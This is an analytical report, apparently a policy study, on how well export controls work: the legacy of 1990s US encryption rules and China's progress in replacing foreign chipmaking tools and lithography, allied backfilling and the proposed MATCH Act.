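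The three dates for a substitute were far apart in this case. Strong foreign products were on sale by the mid-1990s, and by 1999 the better ones matched American specialist products. But foreign products did not replace American general-purpose software. Even Wolfe, who thought the controls futile, put the American share of software used overseas at more than 80 percent in 1998. Foreign programmers could copy an algorithm from a book, but they could not copy Microsoft's customer base or sales network.

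### After the controls

The government processed 1,749 licence applications for encryption in the 1999 fiscal year and 341 in 2001, as most products stopped needing a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) presents the new rules as enough to keep American industry in the lead, but the bureau was judging its own policy and gave no market shares. American companies had lost little of the market for general-purpose software, so they had little to win back. It is less clear whether they won back specialist customers from companies like Brokat.

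In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the George Washington University survey 17 years later and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. The number of foreign products had fallen by about a third since 1999, which might suggest that foreign companies lost ground once American companies could compete freely. But the American share of all products had also fallen, from 59 percent in 1997 to 37 percent, which suggests that foreign companies gained ground.

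Neither comparison is very useful, because the later survey covered a different market. Schneier and colleagues found very few of the 1999 products still on offer, and Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report* notes that 44 percent of the foreign products in the later survey were free.

They also interpret the 1999 survey as evidence that export controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption. That is fair for a determined user, who needs only one good product, but it does not follow for the much larger number of people who use whatever encryption comes with their browser.

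The weak export versions also caused trouble long after 2000. When a browser connects to a secure website, they first agree on an encryption method and exchange the information needed to create a shared key. The export rules of the 1990s limited the public keys used in this exchange to 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer than the keys described earlier because attackers have faster methods than trying every possible key. Many websites still offered the 512-bit option in 2015, although modern browsers no longer requested it.

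In March 2015, researchers, including a team at INRIA, announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network could alter a browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website then sent a 512-bit key, which many browsers accepted because of programming errors. The attacker could break that key within hours using rented computers. Some websites used the same key for many connections, so the attacker could then read or change the traffic of later visitors.

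Two months later another group announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman, a different way of agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the rules for setting up the connection, so even a browser that followed them correctly could be vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable websites used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of calculation on that number, an attacker could break each new connection in about a minute. Both flaws exposed Americans as well as foreigners, 15 years after Washington had stopped requiring weak encryption.

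The 512-bit limit affected products for two decades, while the promise of key recovery produced little in two years. A company could meet the limit on its own, at little cost, by adding a weak option to its software. Key recovery required new services to hold the keys, customers who trusted those services, and the cooperation of foreign governments.

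## Chipmaking equipment: how far China has replaced foreign tools

By 2025 Chinese firms had won about a tenth of the world market for several kinds of chipmaking tool, though almost none of the market for lithography tools. Programmers abroad put strong encryption back into Netscape's browser in 15 hours because they had its source code, but nobody can copy a chipmaking machine that way. The machine may contain parts that only one or two companies know how to make, and a chipmaker will not trust it until it has run for months without spoiling wafers.

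### A control that ended because China had its own machines

The United States has already dropped a control on one type of chipmaking tool because a Chinese company could supply it. In February 2015 the Commerce Department announced a finding of foreign availability for plasma etching machines, which use electrically charged gas to cut patterns into a wafer. Such a finding requires a foreign supply large enough to make the control ineffective. The supplier was Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company whose founders had worked for the American toolmakers Lam Research and Applied Materials.

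However, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, American firms still made 59 percent of world sales of dry etching tools (the category that includes plasma etching) in 2024, while Chinese firms' share had risen from about 2 percent in 2019 to only 11 percent. By then, a substitute good enough to end the control had been on sale for at least nine years. AMEC has meanwhile improved its machines. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that chipmakers use them on production lines for 5-nanometre chips.

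### The rules since 2019

The later controls began with the most advanced machines and spread to most of the factory.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, under American pressure, withholds the licence for the EUV machine that SMIC had ordered |
| December 2020 | The United States adds SMIC to the Entity List |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts tools, parts and American staff for Chinese plants that make advanced chips |
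| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands begin to require licences for some advanced tools, including newer immersion DUV machines |
| December 2024 | The United States controls more types of tool and adds many Chinese toolmakers to the Entity List |

The 2022 rule counted a plant as advanced if it made processors of about 16 nanometres or finer, working memory of 18 nanometres or finer, or storage memory with at least 128 layers. An American company could therefore still sell many of its machines to a Chinese plant that made older chips, but not to an advanced one.

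ASML, the Dutch company that makes all the world's EUV machines, told Reuters that no customer in China had ever bought one, according to a copy of the report on SemiWiki. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers still buy large numbers of less advanced DUV machines, though Dutch rules restrict some of the advanced models. China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026.

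### Gains by type of tool

*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, September 2026) updates CSET's market shares with figures for 2025. The table combines the 2025 figures with the earlier data.

| Tool | What it does | Chinese gain in world share, 2019–2024 | Chinese world share, 2025 | Leading country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Flattens the wafer between steps | 8 points | 12.6% | United States, 60% |
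| Etching and cleaning | Cuts patterns and removes residue | 6 points | 10.2% | United States, 59% (dry etching only) |
| Deposition | Lays thin films on the wafer | 6 points | 9.8% | United States, 61% |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | almost none | 0.2% | Netherlands, 79% |

The largest gain in 2025, 2.8 points, came in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Chinese firms had lost share in these machines over the previous five years.

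Chinese firms have done better with simpler tools. CSET describes polishing machines as less complex than other fabrication tools, and almost all of the Chinese gain there came from one company, Hwatsing. The same pattern appears within deposition. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, raised its share of physical vapour deposition, an established way of coating wafers with metal, from 1 percent in 2019 to 10 percent in 2024. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips, Chinese firms had a share of less than 1 percent, which had not grown.

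China gained some of its market share by acquiring a foreign company rather than developing its own tools. Chinese and Japanese firms tie for first place in machines that strip away the light-sensitive coating after printing, with 35 percent each. The leading supplier is Mattson, an American-based company that a Chinese state investor acquired in 2016. The market for these machines is also small, worth about $300 million in 2024, compared with about $18.5 billion for dry etching tools.

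These are shares of world sales, and Chinese toolmakers sell mainly at home, so their share of the Chinese market is much higher. If Chinese plants bought a third of the world's deposition tools and Chinese toolmakers sold to nobody else, a world share of 9.8 percent would mean 29 percent of the Chinese market. CSET's data do not record where each sale took place, so they do not show the actual domestic share. They also exclude tools that a large company makes only for its own factories, so they could omit some of Huawei's work.

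### A third of the machines, a quarter of the money

In 2025, Chinese tools accounted for about 23 percent of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment and 35 percent of the machines in their factories, according to data from the Chinese research firm Jiwei cited in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (Lee Hyung-doo, 2026), a South Korean news report. Their share of machines had been 25 percent a year earlier. In South Korea, which has a much older chip industry, domestic tools make up only about 20 percent of the machines.

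Price explains much of the difference. A count of machines treats a cleaning tool and a lithography machine as equals, although the lithography machine may cost many times as much. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts lithography at nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking tools, and almost all of that money goes to ASML and two Japanese companies. If both of Jiwei's figures covered the same machines, we could work out the average price of a Chinese tool relative to a foreign one:

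(23 ÷ 35) ÷ (77 ÷ 65) ≈ 0.55

The average Chinese machine would cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese toolmakers may charge less for machines that do the same job, but they also sell mostly the cheaper kinds of machine.

The 35 percent probably covers only the machines that factories installed during 2025, although Lee Hyung-doo takes it to cover every machine already in them. The Chinese share of all installed machines changes slowly because old machines stay in place for years. If Chinese firms had supplied 60 percent of new machines in 2025, factories would still have had to add 40 machines for every 100 they already owned to raise that share from 25 to 35 percent, which is hard to believe. The summary in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) also fits the narrower reading. If that reading is right, Chinese firms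 supply about a third of new machines, and foreign machines make up a larger share of those in the factories than the headline suggests.

### Why the weakest step limits the whole factory

A wafer has to pass through every step, so a factory can finish only as many wafers as its most limited step can handle:

output = the smallest of the capacities for printing, etching, deposition, polishing and so on

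A country that has replaced nine of ten kinds of foreign chipmaking tool with its own still cannot build another factory if nobody will sell it the tenth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory can etch, coat and polish 50,000 wafers a month but has enough lithography machines for only 10,000. It can finish only 10,000 a month, and buying more etching machines would not increase that.

Lithography limits Chinese chipmaking even more without EUV. A layer that needs four exposures takes about four times as long on a DUV machine as a layer that needs one. Multiple exposures also require more etching and deposition, which brings extra business to the Chinese toolmakers that are already doing well.

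Small differences in tool quality compound over the many steps of making a chip. If there are 500 steps and each ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61 percent of the chips survive. If each step ruins two in a thousand, only 37 percent do. A chipmaker can therefore have good reason to refuse a domestic tool that seems almost as good as the foreign one, and domestic toolmakers can take a long time to get from a first substitute to one that matches the foreign tool.

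Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, which SMIC makes without EUV, was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. But the research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old Android flagship phone (Kwang and Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

Foreign leverage over China's advanced factories has thus fallen much less than the market shares might suggest, but it has also moved from one country to another. American firms lead in polishing, etching and deposition, where China has gained most. They do not make the lithography machines that China still cannot replace. A threat to withhold an American polishing machine is worth less than it was in 2019, and Washington now depends more on the Dutch government for a threat that would still hurt. (ASML's machines do contain American parts, which gives Washington some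 say over them.)

Lithography also needs special materials. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion DUV machines use. A Chinese machine would still need that coating from abroad.

### A Chinese immersion DUV machine

An immersion machine puts a thin layer of water between its lens and the wafer, which focuses the light more sharply than air would and lets the machine print smaller patterns. SMIC makes its most advanced chips on ASML's immersion machines, so a Chinese version would matter more than any other tool China could realistically build soon.

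In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making such machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC and two other large chipmakers. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which has two state-owned shareholders and had disclosed nothing about its work. It had taken in teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a toolmaker that Huawei backs. China's 2015 roadmap had called for production before 2025, so the machine was at least a year and a half late.

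Five machines are few compared with ASML's output. ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year and has an estimated 98.7 percent of the market, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a later Financial Times figure of 12 Chinese machines by the end of 2026. Even 20 a year would be only about 15 percent of the number ASML delivers, and an even smaller share of capacity if the Chinese machines are slower.

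Aishengna's lithography machine reportedly prints features for 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with several. A factory also needs to know how many wafers the machine prints in an hour and how accurately it aligns each pattern with the one below. ASML's best immersion machines print 330 wafers an hour and align patterns to within 2.5 nanometres. Aishengna has published neither figure, so it is unknown how much slower its machine is. Alignment matters most when a factory exposes the same layer several times, since the separate exposures have to fit together.

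JP Morgan's analysts made a similar point after the July report, adding that a machine has to stay reliable over thousands of wafers. Testing has been slow. SMIC has had a Chinese immersion machine since September 2025 and was still testing one a year later. The person who described Aishengna's work to Reuters said its machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. According to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*, the bank UBS puts Chinese lithography at roughly ASML's 2004 level and expects the machines to need several more years to approach ASML's productivity.

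The machine may not be entirely Chinese either. The Financial Times reported that the main model, which Yuliangsheng helped develop, uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the Chinese developers cannot order more lenses, they can build only as many machines as their existing supply allows, unless a Chinese company learns to make the lenses.

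SMEE gives a more encouraging account of its own machines, saying in DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) that more than 90 percent of the key components in its lithography systems come from China and that it is moving into volume production. But a share of components has the same flaw as a share of machines, because lacking a single component, such as the lens, may be enough to stop production.

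China has therefore shown that it can build an immersion machine, and it may be about to sell its first usable substitute, but it has not shown that a factory can use one profitably. Even a poor machine would reduce foreign leverage somewhat, because a chipmaker that lost access to ASML could fall back on it.

### EUV prototypes

An EUV machine usually makes its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin. Mirrors direct the light to the wafer because ordinary lenses would absorb it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a complete prototype. It produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips and was still years away from production.

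In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a 15-watt prototype of the light source alone, again with a claim of 90 percent Chinese components. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that mass production is three to five years away and that power and long-term stability are the main obstacles. Commercial machines have used sources of about 250 watts or more. At 15 watts, an exposure would take roughly 17 times as long, so an expensive machine would process far fewer wafers a day.

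South Korean engineers interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) thought that China's announcements about EUV served partly to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls were futile. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, recalled that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. He added that a Korean firm could also claim to have made EUV light and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial chipmaking. Experts doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. That may prove too pessimistic, but the prototypes so far do little to contradict it.

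### Machines that chipmakers bought in advance

Chinese chipmakers have prepared for tighter rules by buying foreign machines early. In September 2026, Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu of the Financial Times reported that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC had bought enough of ASML's DUV machines to cover three years of expansion, according to a summary in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量*, 2026).

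Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC made the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro with American machines it had acquired before the October 2022 rules. The phone's Chinese-made chip had surprised Washington in 2023. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that SMIC had stockpiled from ASML. SMIC's engineers did skilled work, but their chips do not show that China had replaced foreign tools.

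A three-year stockpile of foreign tools weakens the threat of a ban on sales, because CXMT and YMTC could keep expanding until it ran out. Stockpiling expensive foreign machines also lowers Chinese toolmakers' share of chipmakers' spending. When the stockpiling stops, that share will rise even if Chinese tools have not improved. Part of any increase from 23 percent over the next few years may therefore reflect only the end of stockpiling.

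But the machines still need spare parts and expert maintenance. After October 2022, American toolmakers withdrew staff from China, and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines, according to Fortune. A bill in Congress would also restrict the servicing of machines already in China, as James (2026) reports in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. If allied governments agreed, such a rule could make the stockpile much less useful.

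### YMTC's target and a crowded industry

YMTC began removing American technology from its production in 2019 and now wants 70 percent of its tools to be Chinese. Li (2026) adds in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that the company's advanced products still depend on foreign tools. If the target refers to the number of machines, and Chinese machines cost 55 percent as much as foreign ones, Chinese tools would account for about 56 percent of YMTC's spending on tools.

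YMTC is in a better position than SMIC to replace foreign tools. It makes storage memory by stacking many layers of cells, which depends heavily on etching deep holes and depositing even films. Printing fine patterns matters less than it does for processors. Etching and deposition are two of Chinese toolmakers' strongest categories, so success at YMTC would not mean that a plant making AI chips could do the same.

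The Chinese tool industry has also divided its efforts. Executives from several leading companies, including YMTC and Naura, have publicly called the industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for a single national effort to build an alternative to ASML, according to Tom's Hardware. In chemical vapour deposition, for example, AMEC became a third Chinese supplier in 2024, joining Piotech and Naura, according to CSET's data. Such competition can lower prices, but each new entrant also needs scarce engineers and time on a chipmaker's production line to test its machines.

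China's lithography industry has started to consolidate. Aishengna has absorbed rival teams, and Huawei has been funding suppliers and persuading factories to try their machines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was acting as project manager for the DUV effort, which needs thousands of suppliers and customers to work together. Huawei's losses from American controls gave it a strong reason to take on this role. Its involvement is some of the best evidence that the controls changed how Chinese companies behaved, even though the DUV effort has not yet produced a competitive machine.

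### Testing whether the controls caused the growth

CSET's analysts believe the controls almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools. This is very likely right, since an advanced factory that cannot buy an American machine has to find another. It is harder to tell how much of the growth would have happened without the controls.

The American rules on advanced factories cover tools for fabricating chips, but generally not the tools used later to assemble, test and package them. In 2025 Chinese firms gained world share mainly in fabrication tools and lost it in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools. One would expect this pattern if the controls were driving substitution.

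The earlier data fit this explanation less well. From 2019 to 2024, the largest Chinese gain that CSET reports was in machines for testing simple chips, where Chinese firms added 24 percentage points and reached 69 percent of the world market, without a ban pushing customers towards them. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, yet Chinese firms still have only 0.2 percent of the lithography market. How hard a tool is to make predicts these shares much better than how strict the controls are, which is consistent with Allen's argument about Chinese industry.

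As with Allen's examples, though, the controls may still have sped up progress within each type of tool. The division into controlled and uncontrolled types is also only rough, because the 2022 rule depends on which factory will use the tool. A Chinese polishing machine might replace an American one that the buyer could not legally have, or one that it could have bought but liked less, and market totals don't separate these two kinds of sale.

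Growth before and after the rules is also hard to compare. In deposition, Chinese firms gained about one point of world share a year from 2019 to 2024, then 2.4 points in 2025. In etching and cleaning, they gained a little over one point a year throughout, with no clear acceleration. The sharpest change was in polishing, where their share rose from 1.5 percent in 2022 to almost 11 percent in 2023, just after the October rule. A sevenfold rise in one year is hard to explain by sales alone. Companies report their own revenue to the firm that supplies CSET's data, and that firm fills gaps with estimates, so part of the jump may come from a change in reporting.

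Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market for all tools are not much help, because the available figures cannot all be right. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) puts the share at 1.2 percent in 2021, 5.6 percent in 2024 and 6.5 percent in 2025, and the whole market at $41.4 billion in 2025. But the Chinese toolmaker Naura's forecast revenue for that year was as much as $7.5 billion, according to China Daily, which would be 18 percent of such a market by itself.

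CSET's series also starts too late to include a calm period to compare with what followed. By 2019 the ZTE case had frightened Chinese companies, and that year the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and YMTC began its campaign. The second phase of China's national chip fund, which put money into toolmakers, dates from the same years. A boom in factory building can also raise Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales, even if each Chinese factory buys no larger a share of its tools at home than before. In 2026 a worldwide equipment shortage gave Chinese chipmakers another reason to buy local machines.

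Etching offers the closest thing to a natural experiment, because Washington lifted the control in 2015 and brought back restrictions for advanced factories in 2022. In 2019, after four years of free trade, Chinese firms had about 2 percent of the dry etching market. By 2024, after the United States had become a less reliable supplier, they had 11 percent. Perhaps Chinese chipmakers had little interest in AMEC's machines until they began to worry about the supply of American ones. But AMEC was also improving its products during this time, and cautious customers can take years to adopt even a good machine. Yearly figures from before 2019 would help separate the two explanations, and purchase records from individual factories would help more.

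Controls probably sped up substitution most in tools that Chinese companies could already make reasonably well. Chinese etching and deposition firms had working products, and the 2022 rule pushed customers who had preferred American machines to buy from them. SMEE and its rivals could not benefit in the same way because they had no immersion lithography machines to sell in 2022.

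## What happens when allies do not follow

A Chinese chipmaker that loses an American supplier may be able to buy from Japan or the Netherlands instead of waiting for a Chinese supplier to catch up. Trade specialists call it backfilling when suppliers in countries that have not matched a control take over the sales it forbids.

Suppose again that a country produces 100 units of value with full access to foreign technology and 40 with none. If it lost American products but could still buy from American allies, it would produce 90. The United States then has leverage of only 10 by itself, while it and its allies together have 60. When allies backfill by selling what American firms no longer supply, they defeat a policy of denial, because the target gets most of what it wanted. But the target still depends on foreign suppliers, perhaps for longer, since a plant that buys a Japanese etching machine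 has less reason to try a Chinese one.

### Exports to China after the American rules

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates how four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023 changed exports to China. It uses monthly trade figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for seven exporters and 32 types of product, including 17 kinds of equipment and 13 kinds of chip. It leaves out rules aimed at single companies, such as Entity List additions.

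A simple before-and-after comparison would mix up the effect of the controls with everything else that happened to the chip industry in those years, such as the pandemic shortage. The study therefore compares four growth rates:

effect = (C to China − C elsewhere) − (U to China − U elsewhere)

C is the growth in exports of controlled products after a rule, and U is the growth in exports of uncontrolled ones. Suppose that exports of controlled tools grew by 80 percent to China and 10 percent elsewhere, while uncontrolled products grew by 20 percent to China and 10 percent elsewhere. The effect would be 70 minus 10, or 60 percentage points. (The study's statistical model does the same thing with proportional changes.)

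| Exporter | Effect on chipmaking tools sent to China | Effect on chips sent to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | no clear change | −22% |
| European Union | +139% | no clear change |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| South Korea | no clear change | no clear change |
| Malaysia | no clear change | no clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

The statistical evidence that American and Japanese chip exports fell is weak. The evidence for the American fall is stronger under a second method, which includes only continuing trade and estimates the fall at 36 percent.

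Tool exports from the six other economies rose by 66 percent on average, to about $11.5 billion a year above their earlier level. Much of this increase may not be backfilling, because American tool exports to China did not clearly fall, which leaves no clear loss of American sales for others to replace. China was also buying far more tools overall, and its total tool imports in December 2023 were nearly double those of a year earlier. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand for broad groups of products, the average increase dropped to about 37 percent.

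Many Chinese buyers were probably stocking up before Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules. The rise in allied tool exports was small at first and grew after about eight months. It was also larger after the November 2023 controls (74 percent) than after those of October 2022 (28 percent), when fewer people expected the allies to join in. If stockpiling explains most of the increase, the American controls raised allied sales mainly by making Chinese companies think more restrictions might follow.

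Another weakness of the trade figures is that a single product code can cover both a machine that American companies may not sell to China and an older one that they may. Higher sales of older American tools could therefore hide a fall in sales of advanced ones. The same problem affects chips. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that American chip exports fell about as much as they would under an export tax of 4 to 7 percent, which is very little for rules that barred the most advanced chips altogether.

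Other countries did not, on average, replace the missing American chips. Their chip exports to China rose slightly in the first months after a new control, then fell by about a third after nine months. Taiwan's exports fell most clearly, probably because TSMC works closely with American companies and must obey the foreign direct product rule. China's growing production may also have reduced its need for imports. Still, the contrast with tools suggests that a country can prevent backfilling without its allies' formal agreement if their companies cannot do without its technology.

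### What the toolmakers sold to listed companies

Company accounts are more detailed than trade statistics. For a report published in October 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party obtained sales figures from the five leading toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

From 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time. The share of the two firms' China revenue that came from these companies grew by half. Over the same period, the three American firms' sales to listed companies fell by 56 percent. In 2024, the American firms sold listed companies $786 million of equipment, while Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. All these sales may have been legal, and some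 of the lists restrict investment or government contracts instead of exports.

The tripling overstates backfilling. Most of ASML's sales cannot have replaced American ones, because no American company makes competing lithography machines. Adding companies to the lists also raised the total. YMTC's purchases, for example, count as sales to a listed company only after it joined the Entity List in December 2022. But American toolmakers' sales to listed companies fell even as the lists grew, so they clearly lost business that their foreign rivals were free to keep.

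However, the 56 percent fall to $786 million was a loss of only about $1 billion, or roughly 2 percent of the three companies' worldwide revenue. The companies also found other Chinese customers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by $900 million, but its sales to all the companies that would be listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that some of the new customers were standing in for the old ones. Controls on named companies can thus also leave a gap on the buyers' side, because an unlisted partner can buy in a listed company's place.

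The allies were not responsible for every gap in the controls, because Washington itself had approved many of the sales to listed companies. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. Officials approved 110 and denied only 22, probably because most of the applications were for older equipment. Partial figures for early 2025 show ASML and Tokyo Electron selling less to listed companies than in 2024, though still more than in 2022.

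### American tools from foreign factories

American toolmakers also found a way to backfill for themselves. Many of the earlier controls applied only to goods that left from American soil, so a company could avoid them by shipping from a plant abroad. In his study for CSIS, Allen estimated how much the three American toolmakers earned from selling equipment to China, and divided this by the value of all the chipmaking equipment that the United States exported there. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, when almost everything they sold to China came from America. It reached 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024. If these three companies accounted for nearly all such exports, the part of their Chinese sales that they shipped from the United States fell from about 63 percent to 32 percent in three years. (Allen published before the end of 2024, so the last figure is an estimate.)

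Industry sources told Allen that companies had first moved shipments abroad to avoid the controls legally. In 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that a new rule would affect tools from its California plant, and mentioned that KLA also had plants in Israel and Singapore. Later, some Chinese customers began requiring suppliers to ship from outside the United States and to remove American citizens from their supply chains. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to larger factories in Singapore, and Lam's largest plant is now in Malaysia. The controls probably do not explain the whole move, because the ratio had already risen to 1.5 by 2020.

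Some of the increase in Singapore's tool exports may therefore have come from American companies, in which case American firms did not lose those sales. This cannot fully explain the increase, because Malaysia's exports show no similar rise even though Lam has a plant there.

Moving production abroad eliminates American jobs, but it need not weaken American leverage much, because Washington can extend its rules to the foreign plants. In December 2024 it used the foreign direct product rule to control many tools made in countries such as Malaysia, Israel and South Korea, including tools made by American subsidiaries. It exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which had introduced similar controls on the most advanced tools.

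### What Japan and the Netherlands left open

Japan's 2023 controls require a licence for 23 types of chipmaking technology, and the Dutch controls cover fewer products. Neither government named China as a country of concern, and Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List, as CSIS noted in *Balancing the Ledger*.

The Dutch controls stopped ASML from selling China its three most capable immersion machines. Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, then dropped to zero, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. But orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. SMIC can use it to make 7-nanometre chips, although it wastes more of them. The United States required a licence for this model only when it was bound for certain advanced plants, so other Chinese companies could buy it and perhaps pass it on. China received 26 percent of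 the immersion machines ASML sold worldwide in 2022 and 70 percent in 2024.

The allies also still let their companies service machines in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron can do this even in plants that make advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments hold most of the power to stop this work, but they may not want to use it for American purposes.

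### Whether the leader has to go first

Supporters of acting alone argue that allies will not give up sales until the leading country has, and that years of negotiation would give the target time to buy whatever it needs. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives both reasons for the American decision to move first in October 2022. Chinese companies were already buying tools as fast as they could, and Washington wanted to prove that it would not ask its allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. It limited the risk of acting alone by identifying 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute.

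Japan and the Netherlands both introduced controls in 2023, which gives this argument some support. Until then, acting alone probably did the United States little harm on equipment that only American companies made, because Chinese buyers had no other supplier.

The delay did more harm for the tools that Japanese and Dutch companies made. *Balancing the Ledger* describes Chinese chipmakers on a "shopping spree" for this equipment during the long wait before the allied rules took full effect. They knew from the American rules what to buy. A private agreement with a common starting date would have given them less warning. But it might have taken longer to reach, and Chinese companies were already stockpiling.

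It is also unclear how much the American example influenced the allies. Washington was pressing both governments and could threaten to apply US law to their companies' machines. This pressure had worked in 2019, when the Dutch withheld SMIC's EUV machine before China could stockpile any. But that case was unusually simple because it involved one type of machine from one company. A package covering dozens of tools from three countries would be much harder to settle in private.

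The case for going first is therefore strongest when nobody else makes the product. When allies also make it, the leader gains more by agreeing on terms with them before announcing controls.

### A deadline for the allies

Some members of Congress think the allies have had long enough and want to set a deadline. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give officials 60 days to identify the bottlenecks. Commerce would then have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allied suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If the talks failed, Commerce would have to apply American controls to the allies' equipment through the foreign direct product rule.

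The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), who is one of the bill's sponsors, says it would also end foreign sales, servicing and technical support for every plant run by SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei and another large chipmaker, Hua Hong. This would close the maintenance gap, but it would also use up much of the leverage the allies still have over those companies.

In late November Congress was negotiating to attach the MATCH Act to its annual defence bill. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had told parliament that the act went "way too far" and that, if it passed, the Netherlands would ask the American administration not to enforce it. According to *Roundup* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, his first aim was to get the act out of the defence bill, and he planned to seek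 support from other European trade ministers. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the act could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, The Hague Insider reported on 2 December in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch government may still give way if the MATCH Act passes. Stan points out that it also criticised American restrictions in 2023, but introduced its own controls that year and later tightened them several times. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* is more doubtful that Washington can align its allies' rules in this way. CoCom members had at least agreed to each other's vetoes, whereas the Act would impose American policy on governments that had rejected it.

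ASML would find it harder than Alcatel did to escape American controls by removing American content. The December 2024 rule can reach a foreign machine that contains a single chip made with American technology, and the Select Committee observes that virtually every complex tool contains one. So ASML would have to replace its American suppliers and also find chips from factories that use no American tools or software. Outside China, such factories are hard to imagine for now. American leverage over ASML is therefore much more durable than over satellite makers, though using it would give European governments a strong reason to look for ways to escape it.

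### Controls on what allies can buy

The MATCH Act concerns what allies may sell, but two other American measures restricted what they could buy. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued one of them, the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 close partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | few limits |
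| Second | most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India | national caps, with more for companies that won special approval |
| Third | countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia | almost none |

The second tier included several NATO members and some, but not all, European Union countries. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, objecting that it would have reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. Because the caps never applied, there is no way to measure how buyers would have responded. But the Polish and Portuguese governments had learned that an alliance with the United States did not guarantee access to American chips.

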